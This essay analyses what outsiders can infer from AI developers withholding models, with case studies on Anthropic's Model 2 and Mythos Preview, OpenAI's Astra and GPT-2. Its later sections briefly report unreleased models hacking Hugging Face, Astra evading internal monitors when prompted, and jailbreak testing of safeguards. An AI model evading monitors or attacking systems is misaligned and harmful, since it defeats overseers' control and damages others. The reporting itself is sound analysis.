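Developers choose which proofs to publish, so a reader also needs to know how often the model failed. OpenAI supplied some of this information in October, when it released 722 manuscripts by its internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, which suggests that most attempts produced nothing worth publishing. However, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product, so most of these results did not depend on enormous spending, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof.

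After OpenAI published the proofs, weakness in mathematics was no longer a plausible reason for withholding the model. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, which suggests that its safety work was unfinished. The proofs don't show whether that was the only reason, because a costly model, a hazardous model or a model that OpenAI wanted to keep from competitors could have produced them.

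Incidents also reveal hidden models. Mills attributes "some of the industry's most shocking safety events" to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A developer doesn't choose its incidents as it chooses its proofs, so they are less likely to show the model at its best. Such an incident is evidence that the model existed and could do damage, and that the developer's controls failed. It is poor evidence of how often these failures happen, because outsiders may never hear of the ones that stay inside the company.

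Outsiders therefore see a skewed sample of withheld models. They hear about the ones that prove famous theorems or break into other companies' systems, but usually not about the disappointing ones. Behemoth is an exception because Meta had announced it. Someone who judged the typical withheld model by the one that solved Navier–Stokes would probably rate it much too highly.

After Mills's report, readers should be nearly certain that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger unreleased models. The report had many sources, and Anthropic took the existence of internal models for granted when it replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The claim that these models are far more powerful than the public ones is less certain, because it comes from unnamed people, some of whom worry about safety and may be inclined to stress the models' power. The proofs do support the claim in mathematics.

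Even so, the two companies keep some of the benefit of Dye's doubt. On any given day, outsiders can be almost sure that a leading developer has an unreleased model, but they may not know whether the developer has finished training it or run the tests they care about. The doubt shrinks when a company names a model, gives its launch date or publishes one of its results.

Reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold stronger models than they sell also change how people read other companies' silence. If the reports are true, it is reasonable to suspect the same of their closest competitors. A competitor with nothing better in reserve can't easily prove it unless outside evaluators with employee-level access are willing to vouch for it.

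## Reading a withheld model when both strength and danger are unknown

The theories of silence so far mostly rank products on a single scale from bad to good. Frontier models need more than one scale, because the ability that makes a model valuable often makes it hazardous too.

Suppose a developer releases a model only when it expects the revenue to exceed the running costs plus the harm, where harm includes lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. A weak model fails this test because few customers would pay for it, and a better one passes. But if harm grows faster than revenue as models improve, the strongest models fail too. The developer then withholds its weakest and strongest models and releases the ones in between.

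The usual ways of interpreting silence work poorly when both strength and danger are unknown. In the earlier examples, buyers valued a silent seller at the average quality of all silent sellers. Here that average could describe a middling model, which the developer would most likely have released. Assuming the worst doesn't help much either, because an investor would conclude that the model is weak, while a security agency would conclude that it is dangerous.

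### Comparing the withholding rates

An outsider does better to ask how often developers withhold each kind of model. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the odds that a withheld model is strong and hazardous rather than weak:

odds after withholding = prior odds × (withholding rate of strong, hazardous models ÷ withholding rate of weak models)

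The prior odds are the outsider's odds before learning that the developer withheld the model. If developers withhold both kinds of model equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the method:

| Kind of model | Share of all models | How often developers withhold it | Share of withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and hazardous | 20% | 60% | 28% |
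| Strong and safe | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Weak | 60% | 50% | 70% |

Out of 100 models, developers withhold 12 that are strong and hazardous, 1 that is strong and safe, and 30 that are weak. The odds that a withheld model is strong and hazardous rather than weak are therefore 12 to 30, or 0.4. The formula gives the same answer, since the prior odds of 20 to 60, or one third, multiplied by the ratio of the withholding rates, 1.2, equal 0.4.

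News that a developer has withheld a model is therefore weaker evidence of danger than one might expect. It raises the probability that the model is strong and hazardous from 20% to 28%, but it also raises the probability that the model is weak from 60% to 70%. The outsider mainly learns that the model is probably not both strong and safe.

Now suppose independent evidence establishes that the model is strong. That rules out the 30 weak models and leaves 13, of which 12 are hazardous, so the probability of hazard rises to 92%. Knowing only that the model is strong would put the probability at 50%, since the example has as many safe strong models as hazardous ones. The rest of the increase comes from the assumption that developers withhold hazardous strong models 12 times as often as safe ones.

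That assumption is probably too generous to developers, who have other reasons to withhold a strong model, such as high running costs or a wish to keep it from competitors. If they withhold 30% of strong, safe models for such reasons, the withheld strong models include 6 safe ones and 12 hazardous ones, and the probability that a withheld strong model is hazardous falls to 67%. If they withhold safe and hazardous strong models equally often, that probability falls back to 50%, and outsiders learn nothing about danger from the decision to withhold.

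Withholding a model points to danger mainly after weakness has been ruled out, and even then only if developers usually release strong models that are safe. A leaked high score in mathematics can therefore be alarming, even though it measures nothing harmful. It rules out weakness, which is the most common innocent explanation for withholding a model.

A developer may withhold a hazardous model for reasons other than the hazard. Suppose cost and secrecy lead developers to withhold 30% of all strong models, hazardous or not, and fear of harm leads them to withhold some additional hazardous ones. Out of 100 models of all kinds, developers then withhold 18 strong ones. Twelve of the 18 are hazardous, but developers would have withheld 6 of those 12 anyway. A withheld strong model therefore has a 67% chance of being hazardous, but only a 33% chance that it would have been released if it were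 not hazardous. Commentators often treat these two probabilities as the same.

### What the example leaves out

Nobody has measured these withholding rates, and outsiders can't calculate them because they don't know how many models of each kind developers train. The result depends heavily on the rate for weak models. If developers withhold only 10% of weak models, because a cheap one still finds customers, a withheld model has a 63% chance of being both strong and hazardous, even before anyone has established that it is strong.

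The example also includes no models that are weak overall but hazardous in one area. A model could be a poor assistant and still be good at biology. Ruling out general weakness would then remove some hazardous models along with the harmless ones.

The third assumption is that evidence of a model's strength gives no further information about how dangerous it is. A mathematical proof comes fairly close to meeting this condition, but a break-in at another company doesn't, because it shows both strength and danger.

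The developer in the example also knows what kind of model it has and can only release it or withhold it. Real developers may be unsure how hazardous a model is, and they can release it with safeguards. According to Goldman (2026), Anthropic did so in June with Claude Fable 5, after calling models of its class too dangerous to release. Release therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. Of the 100 models in the example, developers release 27 strong ones, 8 of which are hazardous.

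### Silence as a sign of confidence

A strong developer might also stay silent, even though it could prove its strength without giving anything up, because it is strong enough not to need the proof. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) called this countersignalling. They had noticed that mediocre students answer a teacher's easy questions, while the best students are embarrassed to.

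Their main example is a job interview. Applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer, with as many at 400 as at 900. The 700s and 900s all had good school grades and can mention them without effort. The 400s had poor grades and would have to lie. The employer will also hear from the applicants' former bosses, who recommend all the 900s, half of the 700s and none of the 400s.

Suppose the employer believes that only the 700s mention their grades. An applicant worth 700 who stays silent has an even chance of being taken for a 900 or a 400. That averages 650, so they do better by mentioning their grades and getting 700. An applicant worth 900 can rely on the boss to rule out the lowest value, so they get 900 by staying silent but only 700 by mentioning their grades. If the drawbacks of lying are enough to deter the 400s, the employer's belief is correct. The best and worst applicants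 stay silent, and those in between mention their grades.

The boss doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If the boss misjudges the best and worst applicants a quarter of the time, the best still expect 712.5 from silence, slightly more than the 700 they would get by mentioning their grades. Silence becomes the worse choice once the error rate passes about 28%. With no boss, the employer would value every silent applicant at 650, and the best would mention their grades too. Countersignalling therefore needs outside information that is fairly accurate and reaches the audience without the sender's help. In a 1995 experiment by Feltovich and his colleagues, many of the strongest players learned to countersignal when such information existed, but almost none did without it.

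Applicants in that example can lie at a cost, but Harbaugh and To's *False Modesty* (2017) showed that good news can stay hidden even if nobody can lie and proof is free. In their example, quality is again spread evenly, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, and anyone above a pass mark of 40 can prove that they passed, but nothing more. Each listener also has a private impression of the sender. The chance that it is favorable equals the sender's quality, so a sender of quality 70 has a 70% chance of meeting a favorable listener.

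If nobody discloses, listeners with a favorable impression estimate the sender's quality at 67, and the others estimate it at 33. On average, a silent sender who barely passed gets an estimate of about 47, and one of quality 100 gets 67. If listeners believe that anyone who boasts of passing barely passed, boasting leads to an estimate of only 40, so everyone stays silent.

This suspicion is reasonable because the sender who barely passed loses only 7 points by boasting, while the best sender loses 27. An unexpected boast is therefore more likely to come from a sender who loses little by it.

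The ordinary outcome, in which everyone who passes says so, is also possible in the same example. If private impressions are better at picking out the very best, there is a third possibility, in which senders between 40 and 87 disclose and those above 87 don't. Which outcome occurs depends on what listeners have come to expect. Harbaugh and To illustrate the pattern with voicemail greetings recorded by economics faculty who all had doctorates. Only 6 of 128 at universities with doctoral programs used a title such as "Dr", compared with 33 of 121 elsewhere. (Local custom may explain some of that difference.)

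People stop withholding good news when the pass mark is demanding, when listeners expected little to begin with, or when the evidence is finely graded. In the example, everyone who passes discloses if the pass mark is above 50. Adding a second mark at 60 has the same effect. Those above 60 disclose, which lowers what listeners expect of the rest, so those between 40 and 60 disclose too.

Benchmark scores are among the most finely graded kinds of evidence, so leading developers publish them for the models they sell, as one would expect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, covers tests from coding to protein design and highlights new records on several outside benchmarks. Countersignalling is more plausible for a coarse claim, such as that a model passed its safety review. If a company advertised this unprompted, people might wonder how narrowly the model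 had passed.

### Whether a leader can afford more silence

The condition about expectations suggests that a leading laboratory can stay silent more safely than a follower can. When listeners expect little of a laboratory, it does better to offer the proof, even if they interpret it grudgingly. A company whose last model disappointed, as Meta's had before Avocado, has few people to vouch for the next one. A leader's next model can be vouched for by customers who use its current models every day, and perhaps by mathematicians who have checked its proofs.

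The odds formula points the same way. Keep the withholding rates from the first example and change only the initial shares:

| Developer | Initial shares: strong and hazardous, strong and safe, weak | Withheld model is strong and hazardous | Withheld model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40%, 40%, 20% | 67% | 28% |
| Follower | 5%, 5%, 90% | 6% | 93% |

These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how withholding a model can look like a sign of danger at one company and of failure at another. Investors will probably assume that a leader's model is strong, so the leader can stay silent with them, but the same assumption will make it harder to reassure a government. A follower's silence is unlikely to alarm a government but may well hurt the company's share price.

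The leader's advantage is limited because its reputation rests on models it has already released, and a new training run can fail. In the table, more than a quarter of the leader's withheld models are weak, and investors who always take withholding as a sign of strength will misjudge them. If the leader keeps failing to release better models, the initial shares should change.

Countersignalling is also hard to identify. A leader that stays silent out of confidence looks the same from outside as one protecting its methods. Protecting methods is usually the simpler explanation, since it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the leader's confidence.

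### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic first disclosed Model 2 in its risk report of August 14, 2026, which assessed risks up to July 15. The company described the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. Employees were using both models "heavily" for coding, generating training data and agentic work. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic said that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them.

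The published figures support the claim that the model was stronger but differ on by how much. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) gives results from CoBench, an internal test built from 449 real research and development problems at Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

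Model 2 had a small lead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) lists 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2, though Model 2's score was highly uncertain. Mythos 5 beats Mythos Preview on this index but loses to it on CoBench, so even the ranking by strength depends on the measure used.

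*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) equates the 1.5-point lead with about a month of progress, but suggests that the lead may understate the model's ability because Anthropic had not given it many general skills. That would fit a model built for internal research, which might be excellent at Anthropic's own work but a poor product for everyone else.

Outsiders interpreted the decision not to release Model 2 in several ways. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributes the decision to increased concerns about cybersecurity and misalignment (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions). The monitor's pages do not represent the OECD's official views. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the same report, but it attributed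 the change to recent cybersecurity incidents and gave Axios a different reason for keeping Model 2 internal. The summary seems to have treated one announcement in the report as the cause of the other.

Some evidence supports the danger reading. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model had carried out one of the cyberattacks that occurred during internal tests, though it doesn't identify the model. According to thezvi, Anthropic also began with a limited internal deployment of Model 2 in places with better controls, which shows that the company took the possibility of harm seriously. The heavy use that followed suggests that it judged the risk acceptable inside the company, but that doesn't settle whether strangers could misuse the model.

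吕 read the disclosure largely as a message to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and describing the risks of a stronger, withheld model could suggest that the company was still at the frontier. The motive is plausible because investors were asking about competition from Chinese open models, one of which came out the same day with coding ability close to Fable 5's. But Anthropic also stressed that Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos Preview, which is odd if the main purpose was to impress. It also disclosed some embarrassing failures. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web judged one of these more serious than anything about Model 2.

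The modest description could be countersignalling, and so evidence of confidence after all. But the theory is best used sparingly, because if boasting and modesty both count as signs of strength, an outsider can't learn much from either without independent evidence. A risk report is also a poor place to look for countersignalling, because Anthropic publishes these reports regularly under its own policy, so mentioning a model in one looks less like an unprompted boast than a special announcement would.

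新智元 saw a familiar cycle in Anthropic's releases. In April the company said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, and two months later it released Fable 5. On this reading, "no plans to release" means "not yet". An analyst known as ChrisGPT was more concerned with what Anthropic could do with the model in the meantime, a concern that withholding it from customers doesn't reduce. As OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, ChrisGPT told Axios that a company that kept developing internally would probably reach human-level general AI first.

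thezvi gave the most cautious reading. It considered it plausible that the model was specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. It also mentioned the low adoption of Fable 5. 吕 reports that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in data from Ramp, a company that tracks such spending. If few customers were paying for the strongest model on sale, Model 2 might not have earned enough to justify a launch, even if it was slightly stronger.

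The odds formula supports this caution for Model 2. Anthropic's account and the heavy internal use make weakness unlikely, although outsiders can't check either. But that would justify a 92% probability of hazard only if the company almost always released strong models that were safe, and its explanation implies that it usually withholds them. If it withholds 95% of hazardous exploratory models and 90% of safe ones, learning that a model was withheld raises the probability that it is hazardous from 50% to only 51%.

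The same report gives this explanation some support. It describes another internal model, Model 1, as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to deploy that one widely either. A company hiding a dangerous model could also call it exploratory, so the statement alone is weak evidence. But calling a model exploratory is less flattering to the company than calling it dangerous, which makes the explanation somewhat easier to believe.

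Model 2 may still have been hazardous. It was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5, and Anthropic already restricted what the public could do with models of that class. So the starting probability that it was hazardous should probably be well above 50%, whether or not the company planned a release. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that Anthropic kept it internal because it was hazardous.

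Anthropic may not have known exactly how hazardous the model was. It was less confident than before in its assessment of the risks from automated AI research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Outsiders who try to infer danger from a developer's choices usually assume that the developer knows more than they do. That is usually true, but Anthropic's measurements were becoming less useful.

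On September 1, less than three weeks after the report, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of what it called its "latest and most capable large language model". They outperformed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most tests. Their training data ran to June, so work on them was probably well advanced by the time Anthropic disclosed Model 2. If a replacement was nearly ready, Anthropic had an ordinary reason not to launch a slightly better model in August.

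The release also shows that a model better than Mythos 5 could still reach the market, at least with safeguards. It doesn't show how Model 2 compared with the new model, because "most capable" may have referred to all the company's models or only those it had released.

By late November there was more direct evidence about why models stay internal. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Withholding rates alone can't show whether a hazardous model was withheld because of its hazards, but such testimony can. However, it describes the debate in November, and Model 2 was an exploratory model from the summer, only slightly ahead of one Anthropic had already released.

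## When a claim of danger can be believed

Few employees tell reporters why their company withheld a model, so outsiders usually have only the company's own explanation. When the company cites danger, people who believe it tend to argue that no company would give up revenue from its best product unless it meant what it said.

Economists call such an action a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can infer from a degree that a candidate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because able people find a degree easier to earn. If everyone found it equally hard, weak candidates would have just as much reason to get one, and employers would learn nothing from it. A costly signal is therefore believable only if it is easier to send for those who have the quality it is meant to show.

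### What a weak laboratory gives up

Withholding a model is a poor signal of strength, because a weak laboratory gives up less revenue by doing so than a strong one. Suppose a weak laboratory could earn 1 by releasing its model and a strong laboratory could earn 10. Suppose also that the weak laboratory would gain 3 in investment, recruits and contracts if people thought its model was powerful. It will then imitate a strong laboratory by withholding its model and calling it dangerous, because it gains more than it gives up.

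The argument from revenue is also circular. An outsider can count withholding the model as a sacrifice only by assuming that it would have sold well, which is the point in doubt.

If the weak laboratory expects to lose 4 on average from exposure, the announcement leaves it 2 worse off than an ordinary release, so it stops imitating. Any expected penalty above 2 would be enough here. The expected penalty is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of exposure, so the loss has to exceed 4 if that chance is 50%, and 40 if it is 5%. A laboratory that shows its model to nobody can therefore make alarming claims about it fairly safely, even if a proven lie would be ruinous.

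A laboratory has much less to fear from exposure if it is telling the truth than if it is lying. A claim of danger is credible only if this difference in risk exists, which depends on somebody being able to check the claim, either immediately or when the model or a similar one reaches the public.

Once someone has confirmed that the model is strong, the lost revenue becomes informative about whether it is dangerous. The table extends the example, again with invented numbers. "Harm avoided" includes only costs to the laboratory itself, such as lawsuits. The table leaves out the penalty for exposure.

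| Laboratory | Revenue given up | Harm avoided | Gain from the claim | Net result of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 | 0 | 3 | +2 |
| Strong, safe model | 10 | 0 | 3 | −7 |
| Strong, hazardous model | 10 | 12 | 3 | +5 |
| Strong, safe model, too little computing power to serve it | 2 | 0 | 3 | +1 |

A laboratory with a strong, safe model and plenty of computing power loses 7 by calling the model dangerous, so it releases the model. If every laboratory with a strong, safe model had that much computing power, confirming a model's strength would be enough to make a claim of danger believable. But a laboratory that can't serve many customers gives up little by withholding its model, so it can gain by calling a safe model dangerous. An outsider therefore needs to know both whether the model is strong and whether the laboratory could have sold it widely.

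### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to concern about malicious uses, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company released a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size.

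OpenAI made its claim cautiously, calling the decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and writing that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics. Press coverage was less cautious. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, described a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release".

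The argument from revenue hardly applies to GPT-2, because OpenAI eventually gave the model away. A laboratory with a worse model could have made the same announcement without losing sales. OpenAI's claim that the model was strong was believable because outsiders could check it. They had the paper and the small model, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a replication from Brown University before OpenAI published its full model. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, points out that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to copy.

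The danger was harder to establish. OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of the model in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model nine months after the announcement. In the meantime it shared the larger versions with four research partners and watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misusing GPT-2 but that OpenAI found no evidence of anyone doing so directly. The people discussing it showed little technical skill, and the researchers believed media attention after the announcement had prompted the talk. They also warned that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe.

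The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. At Cornell, researchers asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small last step as a reason to release the full model. By this measure, most of the danger was already public by August. (The scores don't measure how cheaply someone could produce such text in bulk, which was part of the original worry.)

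GPT-2 was as strong as OpenAI had said, but the feared harm did not appear while people were monitoring for it. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, MIT Technology Review found opinion divided. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release "a useful experiment", while other researchers thought the replications had made withholding pointless. Seven years later, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* judged the concern about GPT-2 overblown. Its use of GPT-2 in an article about another company suggests that a doubtful warning may also hurt the credibility of whoever issues the next one.

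### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei co-signed the GPT-2 announcement. In April 2026, as Anthropic's chief executive, he was responsible for a much stronger claim, that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model. The system card rated the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low, and concluded that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if Anthropic released the model to everyone. The decision rested largely on cybersecurity and the company's judgment. This makes the claim of danger harder to check, because outsiders had no published threshold to compare with the results, but it also means Anthropic was not merely complying with a rule.

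Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to the model for defensive work, so dozens of companies could check whether it was as good as Anthropic said. Several were large technology companies with their own security teams, and some of these also competed with Anthropic, so inviting them would have been unwise if the model were weak.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6,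 Anthropic's previous best.

These results confirm that the model was strong and give some support to the claim that it was dangerous. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In the same tests, the model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

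Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the first reports implied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in the same institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Mythos Preview kept its lead on the longer corporate simulation, which it eventually finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3.

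### What the software fixes show

Confirmed fixes are probably the best public evidence about Mythos Preview, because the people who maintain a program know its code and have no reason to repair a flaw that isn't there. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. This isn't a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the difference is large.

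In April, critics noted that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. In May, Anthropic published figures that partly addressed this. The model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

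Repairs came much more slowly. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had fixes by May 22. Openwall (2026), quoting the company's dashboard from that day, gives 97 fixes among 1,596 reported flaws of all severities. Anthropic attributed the low number to how recently it had reported the flaws and to the workload of maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. The number of fixes is therefore weak evidence of how many of the other flaws were real, but it limits how many of the findings outsiders could confirm.

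In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. The UK results give him some support, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the narrow tasks. Mozilla's experience counts against him, at least for the comparison with Anthropic's earlier model. Anthropic withheld the details on the grounds that publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, which is reasonable, but a company with exaggerated findings could give the same reason.

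Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the project. He found 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed flaws, and could not reconcile the second figure with the 421 fixes listed on Anthropic's dashboard. Among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. For curl, a widely used program for transferring data, five reported findings yielded one confirmed vulnerability.

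Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and he still considers tools like Claude very valuable for finding them. His figures weaken Anthropic's claims about the number and severity of the flaws more than its claim that the model could find real ones. Even 202 confirmed fixes in widely used software would be surprising from a weak model. But a fix doesn't show that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaw, or that an attacker could have done much with it.

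Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to exploit software flaws bear more directly on danger. Understanding AI reports that Mythos Preview produced a working attack on one component of Firefox 72% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so less than 1% of the time. The test left out the browser's other defenses, and most successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. As with the UK simulations, the results show the improvement over earlier models more clearly than the harm the model could have done in the real world.

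### Fable 5

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public within three weeks.

Instead of releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model of similar or somewhat greater ability. It came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only approved organizations could buy Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of these safeguards.

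Outsiders tried to break the safeguards before the launch. Participants in a program that paid for successful attacks found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such methods completely was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. The company was promising less than safety, but this was consistent with what it had asked for in April.

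### Astra

OpenAI made its first public statement about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7 while the model was still in development. The day before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

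"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim because it describes the company's uncertainty as much as the model. OpenAI could have stood by it even if Astra had later fallen short. But the company also said that government agencies and outside organizations would test the model, and it was planning a release, so it could expect others to check the claim fairly soon. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who confirmed that the company had told the administration about the delay, and a government might be less forgiving of an exaggerated warning than an investor would.

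OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. These measures set OpenAI back if the company described them accurately, but a weak laboratory would lose less than a strong one by pausing its training, just as it loses less by withholding a model. The pause also came after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an incident in which OpenAI says Astra took no part. The company would have needed to tighten its security after that incident even if Astra had been harmless.

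The claim became firmer on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released the model. Selected organizations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

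OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supplied the evidence. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of them in training. So the company built a newer test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas. It broke into the standard release of the browser after 41 hours in total and into the operating system within 12 hours.

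An outside company's results were less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and devices, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That result doesn't fit easily with a threshold that mentions many hardened systems. The model may have had different amounts of time and computing power in the two sets of tests. OpenAI also kept the names of the products secret while their makers worked on repairs, so readers can't judge how well protected the products were.

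There is therefore good outside evidence that Astra was much more capable than its predecessor. The claim that it crossed the Critical threshold depends more on OpenAI's own tests. The company had some reason not to exaggerate, because its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model even during internal use. It also published findings unlikely to help sales. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

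### Marketing and computing cost

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. Anthropic had something to gain. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported that the company was worth about $380 billion and was said to be preparing to go public. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, told her that Glasswing was good for Anthropic's brand and would appeal to the chief security officers of large companies.

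Any developer, honest or not, benefits when people think its model is powerful, so this motive is poor evidence that a claim of danger is false. It is a good reason to ignore the announcement itself and look at the outside tests and the repaired software, which the motive gives no reason to discount.

If restricting a model and warning about it are marketing, as Altman charged, OpenAI later engaged in marketing too. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that OpenAI also gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, and in September OpenAI did much the same with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so a reputation for dangerous hacking skill could help it find customers. Still, two competitors with access to their own test results chose similar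 limits, which is somewhat easier to explain if the hazard was real. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere, since one company may copy another's successful publicity.

The argument about computing cost is stronger, because a company could have this reason to withhold a model even if the model were neither weak nor especially dangerous. Understanding AI quotes a leaked draft of Anthropic's announcement that called the model "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic was already limiting customers' use at busy times, and its annualized revenue had more than doubled in under two months, to $30 billion. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the computing power to serve Mythos widely.

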